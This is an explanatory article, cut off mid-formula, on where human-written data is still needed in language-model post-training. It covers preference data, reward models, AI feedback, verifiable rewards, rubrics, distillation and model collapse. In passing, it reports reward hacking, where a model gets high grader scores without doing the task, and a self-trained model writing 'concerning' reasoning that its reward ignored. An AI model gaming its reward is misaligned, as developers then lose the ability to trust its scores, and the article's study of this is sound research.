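# Where human-authored data remains necessary in the post-training of language models

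## What post-training data is and what people contribute to it

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts tokens well across a huge collection of text. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", it may produce another exam question instead of an answer. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts, turning it from a text predictor into an assistant.

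Post-training data consists of example answers, preferences between answers, labels, grading criteria and written rules. It counts as human data if a person produced it and as synthetic data if a model did. People wrote most of the data for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that served as the template for ChatGPT. Models now write most post-training data, and researchers disagree about how much of the rest must still come from people.

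### One prompt, stage by stage

In instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model writes a good answer to a prompt, such as the sky question, and the developer trains the model to reproduce that answer. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers usually count only its prediction errors on the answer, not on the prompt, so it learns how to respond and not how to ask, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training. In *Training Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says this stage of InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly from other models.

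The tuned model now generates two answers to the same question. In Lambert's lecture example, one answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than longer ones, while the other trails off with "it's basically just physics". An annotator, who may be a person or a model, picks the better answer. A collection of these choices is called preference data. Developers gather comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*. He also warns that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be false.

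No developer can have people compare every answer a model will ever give, so the next step is to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in a way that matches the recorded choices. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength p, and the chance that A wins is p_A / (p_A + p_B). A neural network more naturally outputs a score r that can be any number, positive or negative, so developers set p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) then gives

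P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives the scattering answer 2.0 and the vague answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that the annotator will choose the scattering answer. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual choice. This loss is 0.20 if the annotator picked the scattering answer and 1.70 if they picked the vague one. In the second case, training raises the vague answer's score and lowers the other's.

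Only the gap between the two answers' scores matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so no score on this scale means "true" or "acceptable". The fitted scores also don't show whether annotators disagreed, or who disagreed with whom. If half of them firmly choose one answer and half firmly choose the other, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as for two answers that nobody could tell apart.

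Reinforcement learning puts the reward model to use. The language model generates fresh answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

A small β leaves the model freer to increase its reward, including by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization, described in *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), which trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It still needs these pairs, so it doesn't change who has to judge them.

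For some prompts, a grader can replace the comparison. A program can check whether the sky answer is one sentence long, and a test suite can check whether code works. A training signal from such an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. No such program can check whether the explanation is good, so developers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a model judge (a language model that scores, compares or labels outputs) mark the answer against it. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* reproduces instructions for writing science rubrics, which call for 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A sky rubric in this format might give five points for naming the scattering of sunlight by air, give three for stating that short wavelengths scatter more, and subtract one for attributing the color to reflection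 from the sea. The scattering answer would score eight points and the vague answer zero.

Graders save people from judging each answer, but someone has to build them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this line of work for the research organisation Epoch AI and found that the leading worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. One founder told them that checking that a model can't exploit a grader this way takes "many many iterations".

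By 2026 many developers were using more of these stages. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to recipes that train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics or coding and then merge them. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is a well-documented case with more than ten specialists. In the merging step, the final model writes an answer and the relevant specialist assigns a probability to each token. Training then raises the probability of the tokens to which the specialist gave a higher probability than the final model did. No person judges anything in this step, so whatever people contributed comes through the specialists' own training.

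### What a person can author

"Human data" covers several quite different jobs, and models have taken them over to very different degrees.

| Contribution | For the sky prompt | Who commonly produces it now |
|---|---|---|
| Example answer | A one-sentence explanation | Models, except on new or very hard tasks |
| Preference | "The scattering answer is better" | People and models |
| Label | "Factually correct" | Models in bulk, experts on difficult cases |
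| Rubric | Five points for naming scattering | Models for individual prompts, experts for reference sets |
| Rule | "Do not simplify an explanation until it is false" | People |
| Audit of model labels | Rechecking a sample of "correct" labels | People, often on items that a model selects |

Models now write nearly all example answers. For its chat data, the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* team took opening prompts from public collections of conversations, had another developer's model write several candidate answers, and used a reward model to choose among them. A model also played the user in the later turns, following strategies that people had written, such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. Outside data vendors helped assemble search problems hard enough to need 50 to 100 searches, and models wrote the solutions. Four months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026)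 largely kept the chat recipe and refreshed it with answers from newer models. In his lecture, Lambert still sees a role for human writers on tasks unlike anything in the existing data, and names healthcare and law.

The sources of preference data are more mixed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, about 50,000 of them from two collections of human judgements. For the rest, the team had a stronger model write deliberately bad answers and a weaker model write good ones, so that the reward model could not pick the better answer by recognising the stronger model's writing. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also trained its reward model on a combination of human preferences and a synthetic safety set. Both reports are unusually open. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance of human and model preferences behind the latest commercial models,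 so the table's second row is based on little public evidence.

A label assigns one item to a category, such as correct or incorrect, or harmful or harmless. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recounts how researchers compared models first with individual crowd workers, then with whole crowdsourcing operations that included monitoring and label cleaning. The models performed well in both comparisons. The paper proposes reserving scarce expert time for cases where several models disagree. This is a sensible way to use that time, but experts would not review cases where the models all make the same mistake.

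Human experts still appear to write better rubrics than models do, even though a rubric only has to state what a good answer would contain. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often has misleading surface appeal, and found that judging with model-written rubrics lagged considerably behind judging with rubrics from human experts. Developers of automatic rubric writers also use human-written rubrics to evaluate their systems. *Rubricon* (2026) compared its generated rubrics with expert ones, including a set that physicians wrote for health conversations.

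A small amount of human writing has the most effect when it sets rules, because a model can apply one page of them to a million labels. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes projects in which people write the annotation guidelines, for instance in medicine, and a model applies them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI divides the work in the same way, with a model critiquing and comparing answers against a written constitution. The survey also covers the reverse, where a model labels everything and people review the items with low confidence. This kind of review can take very little human work. After translating safety examples into six languages, the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* team used a program to translate them back into English and discard those that had drifted too far from the original, about 10 to 15 per cent. People then looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring translations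 to confirm that the filter was catching real failures.

The table omits prompts because they are requests, not judgements, but people still supply many of them, and they determine which subjects the model trains on. *Thomson* (2026) collected queries from people and plotted them against open post-training data. The queries formed a dense cluster in a region that the open data barely covered.

### Price, noise and bias

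The price gap explains much of this shift. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that one preference judgement costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, from a person and less than $0.01 from a leading model. Human labour also involves delays and waste. A contract of about $500,000, which Lambert describes as small, might run for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

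Cheap labels have moved spending on people towards harder work rather than ending it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a single reinforcement learning task with its grader usually costs $200 to $2,000. Several firms that used to sell mainly human labels now sell such tasks.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias, so price alone can't decide between them. Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next, and combining repeated judgements reduces it. If annotators each err 30 per cent of the time, independently, the majority vote of eleven is right about 92 per cent of the time. Bias is error that always points the same way, so repetition doesn't reduce it. If a model judge favours long answers, training on more of its labels will still teach the next model to be long-winded. One well-documented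 bias is that model judges tend to rate their own answers above those of other models.

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls the rule colloquial, something he heard in early debates, and nobody has measured it across the whole of post-training. Human annotators also share biases. They reward flattery and length, and give too much weight to how an answer opens. Whether human data has low bias also depends on whose judgement it is meant to capture. InstructGPT's roughly 40 labellers were mostly English speakers, and OpenAI's researchers said that the group did not represent everyone who would use the model. Averaging the labellers' judgements more carefully would give a better estimate of the group's views, but would not make the group more representative.

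### Three meanings of "necessary"

Disputes over human data often run together three claims that call for different evidence.

Human data may be necessary for performance, meaning that the trained model does worse without it. A developer can test this by replacing the human data with synthetic data, training again and comparing the results.

Human-authored data may instead be necessary for detection, because without it nobody could tell whether the model had gone wrong. Synthetic labels might train a model as well as human labels would, but the developer would still need some trusted human labels to find that out. An experiment that replaces human data with synthetic data therefore cannot settle by itself whether human data is necessary. This is particularly true if a model judge scores the outcome, because a judge with the same bias as the training data will score the model as if nothing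 was lost.

Human data may also be necessary for participation, meaning that people must take part no matter how accurate a model is without them. Even if a pollster could predict an election perfectly, citizens would still need to vote, because voting is also how they exercise authority over the result. Some people make similar claims about post-training, such as that the public should have a say in a model's rules or that a named person should answer for a medical label. Better models do not refute these claims, which must be defended or disputed with arguments about legitimacy or responsibility.

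There are three main views on how much human data post-training needs. The first is that models can supply almost all of the data, with people writing little more than the rules and the automatic checks. The second is that human data is needed everywhere, because models trained on model output inherit its errors and lose variety, which in extreme cases is called model collapse. The third, more limited view is that models can take over most of the work, but people are still needed to represent the views of different groups, be answerable for labels, judge truth, and label safety data.

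## The view that models can supply almost all post-training data

The case for letting models supply almost all post-training data begins with the fact that people write slowly and cannot write answers beyond their own ability. According to Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, models became reliable enough to write and grade training data at about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Within a year or two, models were writing better answers than most people could at scale. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Absolute Zero* that a system that becomes more capable than people may have little left to learn from tasks that people set.

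Three techniques support this view. Distillation replaces the people who write example answers, Constitutional AI replaces the annotators who compare answers, and verifiable rewards replace the people who grade them.

### Distillation

Distillation usually means training a weaker model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, discards answers that fail some check, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. The developer's computing budget, rather than the supply of writers, then limits the size of the dataset. Stanford Alpaca, an early dataset from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning problems, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to Lambert. One person writing 1,000 words an hour would need 7.5 million hours to write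 that much, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

A student model trained to copy a teacher's text learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd token can create a context the training data never covered, where the student is more likely to make another mistake. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, a student that errs at a rate of ε per step can accumulate a loss that grows as εL² over L steps.

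On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write while the teacher grades. For each token a that the student wrote after the text s, the training signal is

A = log π_T(a | s) − log π_θ(a | s)

where π_T is the teacher's probability for that token and π_θ the student's. If the teacher gives the token 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. With the numbers reversed, the signal is −1.1. In the imitation analysis the loss now grows only as εL, although Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models and not a guarantee. The *Nemotron 3 Ultra* team merged its specialists in this way. Lambert also lists Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that developers trained with new forms of distillation.

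The best model has no stronger model to learn from, so some developers use a model as its own teacher. The coding company Cursor did this with Composer 2.5, which it built on the open model Kimi K2.5. A judge model checked Composer's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found one. Training then moved Composer's output closer to what it would have written with the hint.

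### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. They started with a model already trained with human feedback to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to bait it into harmful answers. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then instructed the model to list what was harmful or illegal in its answer, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. The new answer advised against the break-in and explained why. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, drawing one of 16 written principles at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers.

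That model next wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave a separate model both answers, marked A and B, along with a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise and polite person would give. They used the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the label, so the label reflected how close the choice was. They trained a reward model on these labels, then ran reinforcement learning as they would with human preferences.

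Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm, with little loss of helpfulness. But when Anthropic collected the human labels, its instructions probably led workers to reward evasive answers. For the final test, it told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections, so the model trained on human labels was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. This weakens the comparison between human and model judgement, but it also illustrates one of the benefits Bai and colleagues wanted, which is that developers who change their minds can rewrite a page of principles much faster than they can collect new labels.

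People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learned from 182,831 model comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people made about 43 per cent of the judgements. People also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, all the initial helpfulness prompts, the principles, and the worked examples that showed the model how to apply them. Bai and colleagues did not try removing the human helpfulness labels. They said their long-term aim was to make human supervision as effective as possible, and that a wider group should rewrite the principles, which they had chosen in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

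Too much training with this method also made the model answer most hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A human reader noticed this, and the researchers reworded the principles in response.

### Swapping human preferences for model preferences

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner test a year later. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), they compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with the same process using AI feedback. They used existing human preference data for summaries, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human choices and another on a model's choices, then used each to train a small language model. To cancel the labelling model's bias towards answers in a particular position, they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

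Human evaluators saw little difference between AI and human feedback on summarization and helpful conversation. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of the untreated model 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for human feedback. For helpful conversation the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. In direct comparisons, the AI-feedback model beat the human-feedback model 50 per cent of the time on summaries and 52 per cent on conversation. The AI-feedback model did better on harmlessness, with 88 per cent of its answers rated harmless, against 76 per cent for human feedback and 64 per cent for the untreated model. Combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

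The gain did not require a much larger labeller either. When the labelling model was the same size as the model in training, evaluators still preferred the trained model's summaries 68 per cent of the time. In another version, the labelling model scored answers from 1 to 10 during training, without a reward model. For helpful conversation, the scorer was the same model that training started from, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66 per cent of the time.

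This is good evidence that model preferences can replace human ones on short, familiar tasks. Lee and colleagues removed human labels from the training data in the AI-feedback runs, but they still used human preferences to choose the labelling model's instructions. They picked the version that agreed best with those preferences on about 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. People also judged the final results to find out whether the replacement had worked.

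### Verifiable rewards and proof checkers

A model judge can be wrong in the same way as the model it trains. A calculator or a test suite does not share a language model's taste for long answers, which is why supporters of synthetic data put most weight on verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, describes a typical version. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, a program gives each a score r, and the training signal for each answer is

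A = r − (average r in the group)

If two of eight answers are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets a signal of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The program needs a reference answer or a set of tests to check against. For mathematics, the Olmo team compared each answer with a reference answer. For much of the coding data, a model rewrote each problem, solved it and wrote the tests. The team kept problems whose solution passed more than 80 per cent of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This would not catch an error if the model misread the problem in the same way when writing the solution and the tests.

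In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied verifiable rewards directly to a pretrained model, with no example reasoning from people or other models. The questions and reference answers still came from curated collections. Zhao and colleagues removed those collections too by having the model generate its own tasks, each consisting of a short program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs. Python runs the code to check the answer.

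The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction q of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − q, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved in seven earns 0.125. Training began from a single example program, which returns its input. Zhao and colleagues note that the model could have started without it.

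Zhao and colleagues' best seven-billion-parameter model, trained on tasks it set itself, averaged 50.4 on nine coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model of its kind, trained on 57,000 curated problems, averaged 48.6. However, Zhao and colleagues' model started from a coding variant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, while the earlier model started from the general version. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general version on self-set tasks, it averaged about 46.8, below the earlier model. Among models that started from the coding variant, the best one trained on curated problems averaged 44.3, well below 50.4. With Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model, training on curated problems gave a slightly higher average than self-set tasks, at 20.5 against 19.2.

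So training a model without human-written problems lowers its scores on these benchmarks only slightly, if at all. People still supplied the three kinds of task, the instructions, the reward formula, a list of forbidden software packages and the benchmarks. Python also checks only the result, not the reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues trained the Llama model, it occasionally wrote reasoning they called "concerning", and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

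Mathematics has an even stricter checker. In a proof language such as Lean, the writer states a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent came with checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles, with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In December Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, and a formal version of the argument passed the checkers.

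These cases are the strongest evidence for the view, because nobody knew the answers and so no human label could have supplied the ground truth. People still chose the questions and made sure that the formal statement matched what mathematicians meant, since a checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Rubrics where no program can check the answer

Most requests have no proof or test suite. Rubrics extend the approach to these requests by breaking a judgement into smaller ones that a model judge can make more reliably. Lambert reproduces a ten-criterion rubric for a request that a museum curator might make, to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. A program could almost check some of the criteria, such as whether the answer names exactly five artefacts. Whether the answer conveys intrigue is still a matter of taste, even though the rubric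 labels this criterion a "hard rule".

A model usually writes the rubric, and its instructions sometimes include a reference answer, so the rubric can draw on expert knowledge without an expert writing any criteria. Lambert judges that training on rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. It has also changed how developers use judges on ordinary conversation. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* replaced a single overall score with the average of scores on separate rubrics.

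Rubrics are less reliable than proof checkers for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written rubrics are still worse than those written by human experts. The judge may also lack the facts it needs to apply a criterion. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drug dosage that a judge must compare with current prescribing information. A judge that sees only the answer and the rubric has to guess whether the dosage is right. Judges that can search or run code are meant to fix this, but their gains so far are uneven, according to the survey.

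### What people still wrote in published recipes

*Olmo 3* documents an almost fully synthetic recipe. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.25 million examples. The reasoning and answers in them came overwhelmingly from models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, but more of the prompts came from people. WildChat, OpenAssistant and Aya, three collections built largely from people's own questions, accounted for about 180,000 of the examples, or 8 per cent. The human share of the prompts is higher than that, because other collections also contain problems that people wrote.

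Its preference data involved no judging. For each of 200,000 prompts, the team used a large Qwen3 model's answer as the better one and a tiny Qwen3 model's answer as the worse one. In a trial on a smaller model, training on the better answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the contrast between better and worse answers raised it to 72.9. The pairs work because the large model is clearly better at mathematics and code, but model size is a much weaker guide to which of two competent replies a person would prefer.

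People also contributed to other parts of the recipe. The final reinforcement learning stage included 7,129 exam questions with answers by subject experts, about 7 per cent of its prompts. Researchers chose between versions of the model partly by trying their own questions on them. Because a teacher model's answers carry over its developer's choices, they also filtered out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

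One experiment in *Olmo 3* comes close to measuring the value of user-written prompts. For the version without long reasoning, the team tested eight additions to the same base data mix. Adding WildChat, which consists of real users' conversations with chatbots, raised the score on a chat benchmark from 5.8 to 19.2. None of the other seven raised it above 6.8. The team did not test an equal quantity of model-written chat prompts, so the gain may come from adding conversational data of any kind.

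NVIDIA's recipes use more human judgement. Like the original *Nemotron-Cascade*, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) drew on human preferences, including votes by visitors to a public model-comparison site, and the team added a synthetic safety set. Preference training for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* used newly collected data, but the team does not specify in its account of that stage who or what labelled it.

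Experts also contribute whole tasks. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares the model before and after training on such tasks. On an office automation benchmark, its pass rate rose from 10 to 33 per cent in human resources but only from 20 to 25 per cent in customer support, a difference that could be chance. These gains show that expert-built tasks are useful, but model-built tasks might have done as well.

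Outsiders cannot determine how much Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models depend on human-written data just by knowing their training methods. A distilled student model, for example, may see no human-written answers even though its teacher learned from many.

| Pipeline | Human share | What people still wrote | Did anyone test removing human data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 43% of preferences | Helpfulness labels, principles, many prompts | Yes for harm labels, no for helpfulness labels |
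| Lee and colleagues | None of the preferences in the AI-feedback runs | Labelling instructions, labels for choosing them | Yes, with similar or better results |
| *Olmo 3* (reasoning version) | None of the preferences; at least about 8% of first-stage prompts | User questions, exam answers | No direct comparison with human preferences |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | About 61% of reward-model pairs | Preferences | No reported test |
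| Zhao and colleagues | None of the training problems, apart from one seed program | Task types, rewards, safety filter | Yes, with mixed but close results |

Attempts to remove human data have succeeded mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer or tasks that are short and familiar. For open-ended conversation with a leading model, the evidence is mostly about what companies buy. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a major competitive advantage, even though academic studies keep finding that synthetic preferences perform about as well. NVIDIA, for example, has used human preferences from the data vendor Scale AI.

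No public study shows what human preference data adds. Lambert raises the possibility that laboratories have private results showing that it gives them finer control over a product's behaviour. They may also buy it as a precaution, since a few million dollars of labels is little compared with the cost of a training run. Lambert also suggests that the advantage comes less from the preferences than from the prompts and indirect feedback that companies gather from their users. Researchers could decide between these explanations by training two otherwise identical leading models, one with human preferences and one without, and having people use both, but nobody has published such an experiment.

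## The view that human data is needed everywhere

In its strongest form, the opposite view holds that every stage of post-training needs fresh human data, because rare cases are lost and errors accumulate wherever model output becomes training data. A model's output is a finite sample of what the model learned, and rare cases, such as an uncommon illness or a minority dialect, are the most likely to be missing from it. The next model never sees those cases, and it adds its own errors to the ones it copies. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) makes a similarly strong claim, that training only on synthetic data makes collapse inevitable and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. Supporters also argue that a student model can't surpass its teacher.

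### How copying shrinks a distribution

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

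A model of people's heights shows how this works. Suppose the model is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ². Each round, it generates M heights, and a new Gaussian is fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those heights most probable. The new mean is the sample average x̄, and the new variance is

v = (1/M) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The sample average always sits at least as close to the sample as the true mean does, so v tends to come out too small. To see by how much, split the squared distances from the true mean into two parts:

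Σ (xᵢ − μ)² = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² + M(x̄ − μ)²

The left side is Mσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the average of M samples has variance σ²/M. This leaves (M − 1)σ² for the middle term, and dividing by M gives

E[v] = (1 − 1/M) σ²

Every round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is (1 − 1/M)ᵗ σ². With M = 100, 99 per cent of the variance remains after one round, about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. The tails shrink much faster. At first, about 1 in 740 heights is at least three standard deviations above the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value, only about 1 in 3 million is that tall, if the mean hasn't moved.

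Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still collapses to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, but a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 50 per cent fall followed by a 50 per cent rise leaves 75 per cent of the original. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the variance in nearly all the others shrinks.

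The same mathematics shows that collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that a Gaussian takes roughly as many rounds to collapse as there are samples in each round. They also show that a word appearing λ times in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). After 100 rounds, a word that appeared 1,000 times has almost certainly survived, while one that appeared once has at most a few per cent chance of surviving. No developer trains 100 generations of models on only the previous generation's output, so the practical worry is losing rare material.

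### The language model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34 on held-out articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and used the model to generate a continuation of each, producing a synthetic dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on for nine generations.

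When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation and trained for longer, performance fell only slightly.

Even the version without original data did not keep getting worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in the 2023 preprint of this work, perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. Shumailov and colleagues also generated text with beam search, which may have made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it drops unusual phrasing by design.

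### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that these experiments throw away old data at each step, whereas developers usually add to what they have. They compared the two policies in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the error of the first model, trained on real data, the error of the nth model is

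replacing data: c × n

accumulating data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65c

After ten generations, replacing the data gives ten times the original error, while accumulating it gives 1.55 times. Accumulating adds less error because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, makes up only a tenth of the total, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the model and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error.

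Language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on short children's stories, showed the same pattern. They got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the stories accumulated. Models still degraded, though more slowly, when a fully synthetic dataset grew at the same rate, so more synthetic data alone did not explain the result.

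GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the data that prevented collapse here was itself synthetic. It prevented collapse because it stayed fixed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as all its training data ultimately comes from stable sources.

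Accumulating data does not prevent all losses. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried it with a model that generates faces, error still rose slowly, and the later faces varied in major features such as gender but no longer had glasses or accessories. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse is unlikely in practice, but they still expect some rare material to disappear and say that the harm often falls on particular subgroups.

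Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. The definition also matters for a proof, cited in *Context Collapse* (2026), that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can halt progress. Collapse there means that adding more data stops helping, not that each generation is worse than the last. The proof also assumes that nobody filters the synthetic data.

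### Filtering, and how good the filter must be

Developers nearly always filter. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this is enough, for a task with two possible labels. Suppose a model mislabels a share p of the examples, and a verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones in what remains if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or

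p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a model trained on the labels a verifier keeps is perfectly accurate if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below a threshold, and perfectly wrong if it is above. For a verifier that keeps 90 per cent of correct labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the threshold is 75 per cent, so filtering could make data usable even when most of its labels are wrong.

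Feng and colleagues also tested filtering on news summaries. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on an eighth of a dataset of human-written summaries, had it summarize all the articles, and kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human versions. A model trained on this selection scored higher than one trained on every human summary in the dataset. This is strong evidence against the claim that training data must be human-written, but the filter needed a human summary of every article. When the researchers had a Llama 3 model choose the summaries instead, the results were about as good as choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2.

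Repeated filtering is also limited by the verifier's accuracy. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in linear regression, a model repeatedly retrained on its own filtered output converges to the verifier's estimate rather than the true value. For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model starts at 8 and halves its distance from 11 each round. The model moves to 9.5, then 10.25, then about 10.6, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in the first two rounds and then rises towards 1, so a developer who checked only those two rounds would conclude that the method worked.

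Yi and colleagues started with an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on the best tenth of its own output, as chosen by a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the retrained model reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on the 60,000 digits. With weaker verifiers, the model stopped improving early or got worse.

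Reinforcement learning tolerates more error, because it compares a model's answers with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a simple condition for graders that mark answers right or wrong:

J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

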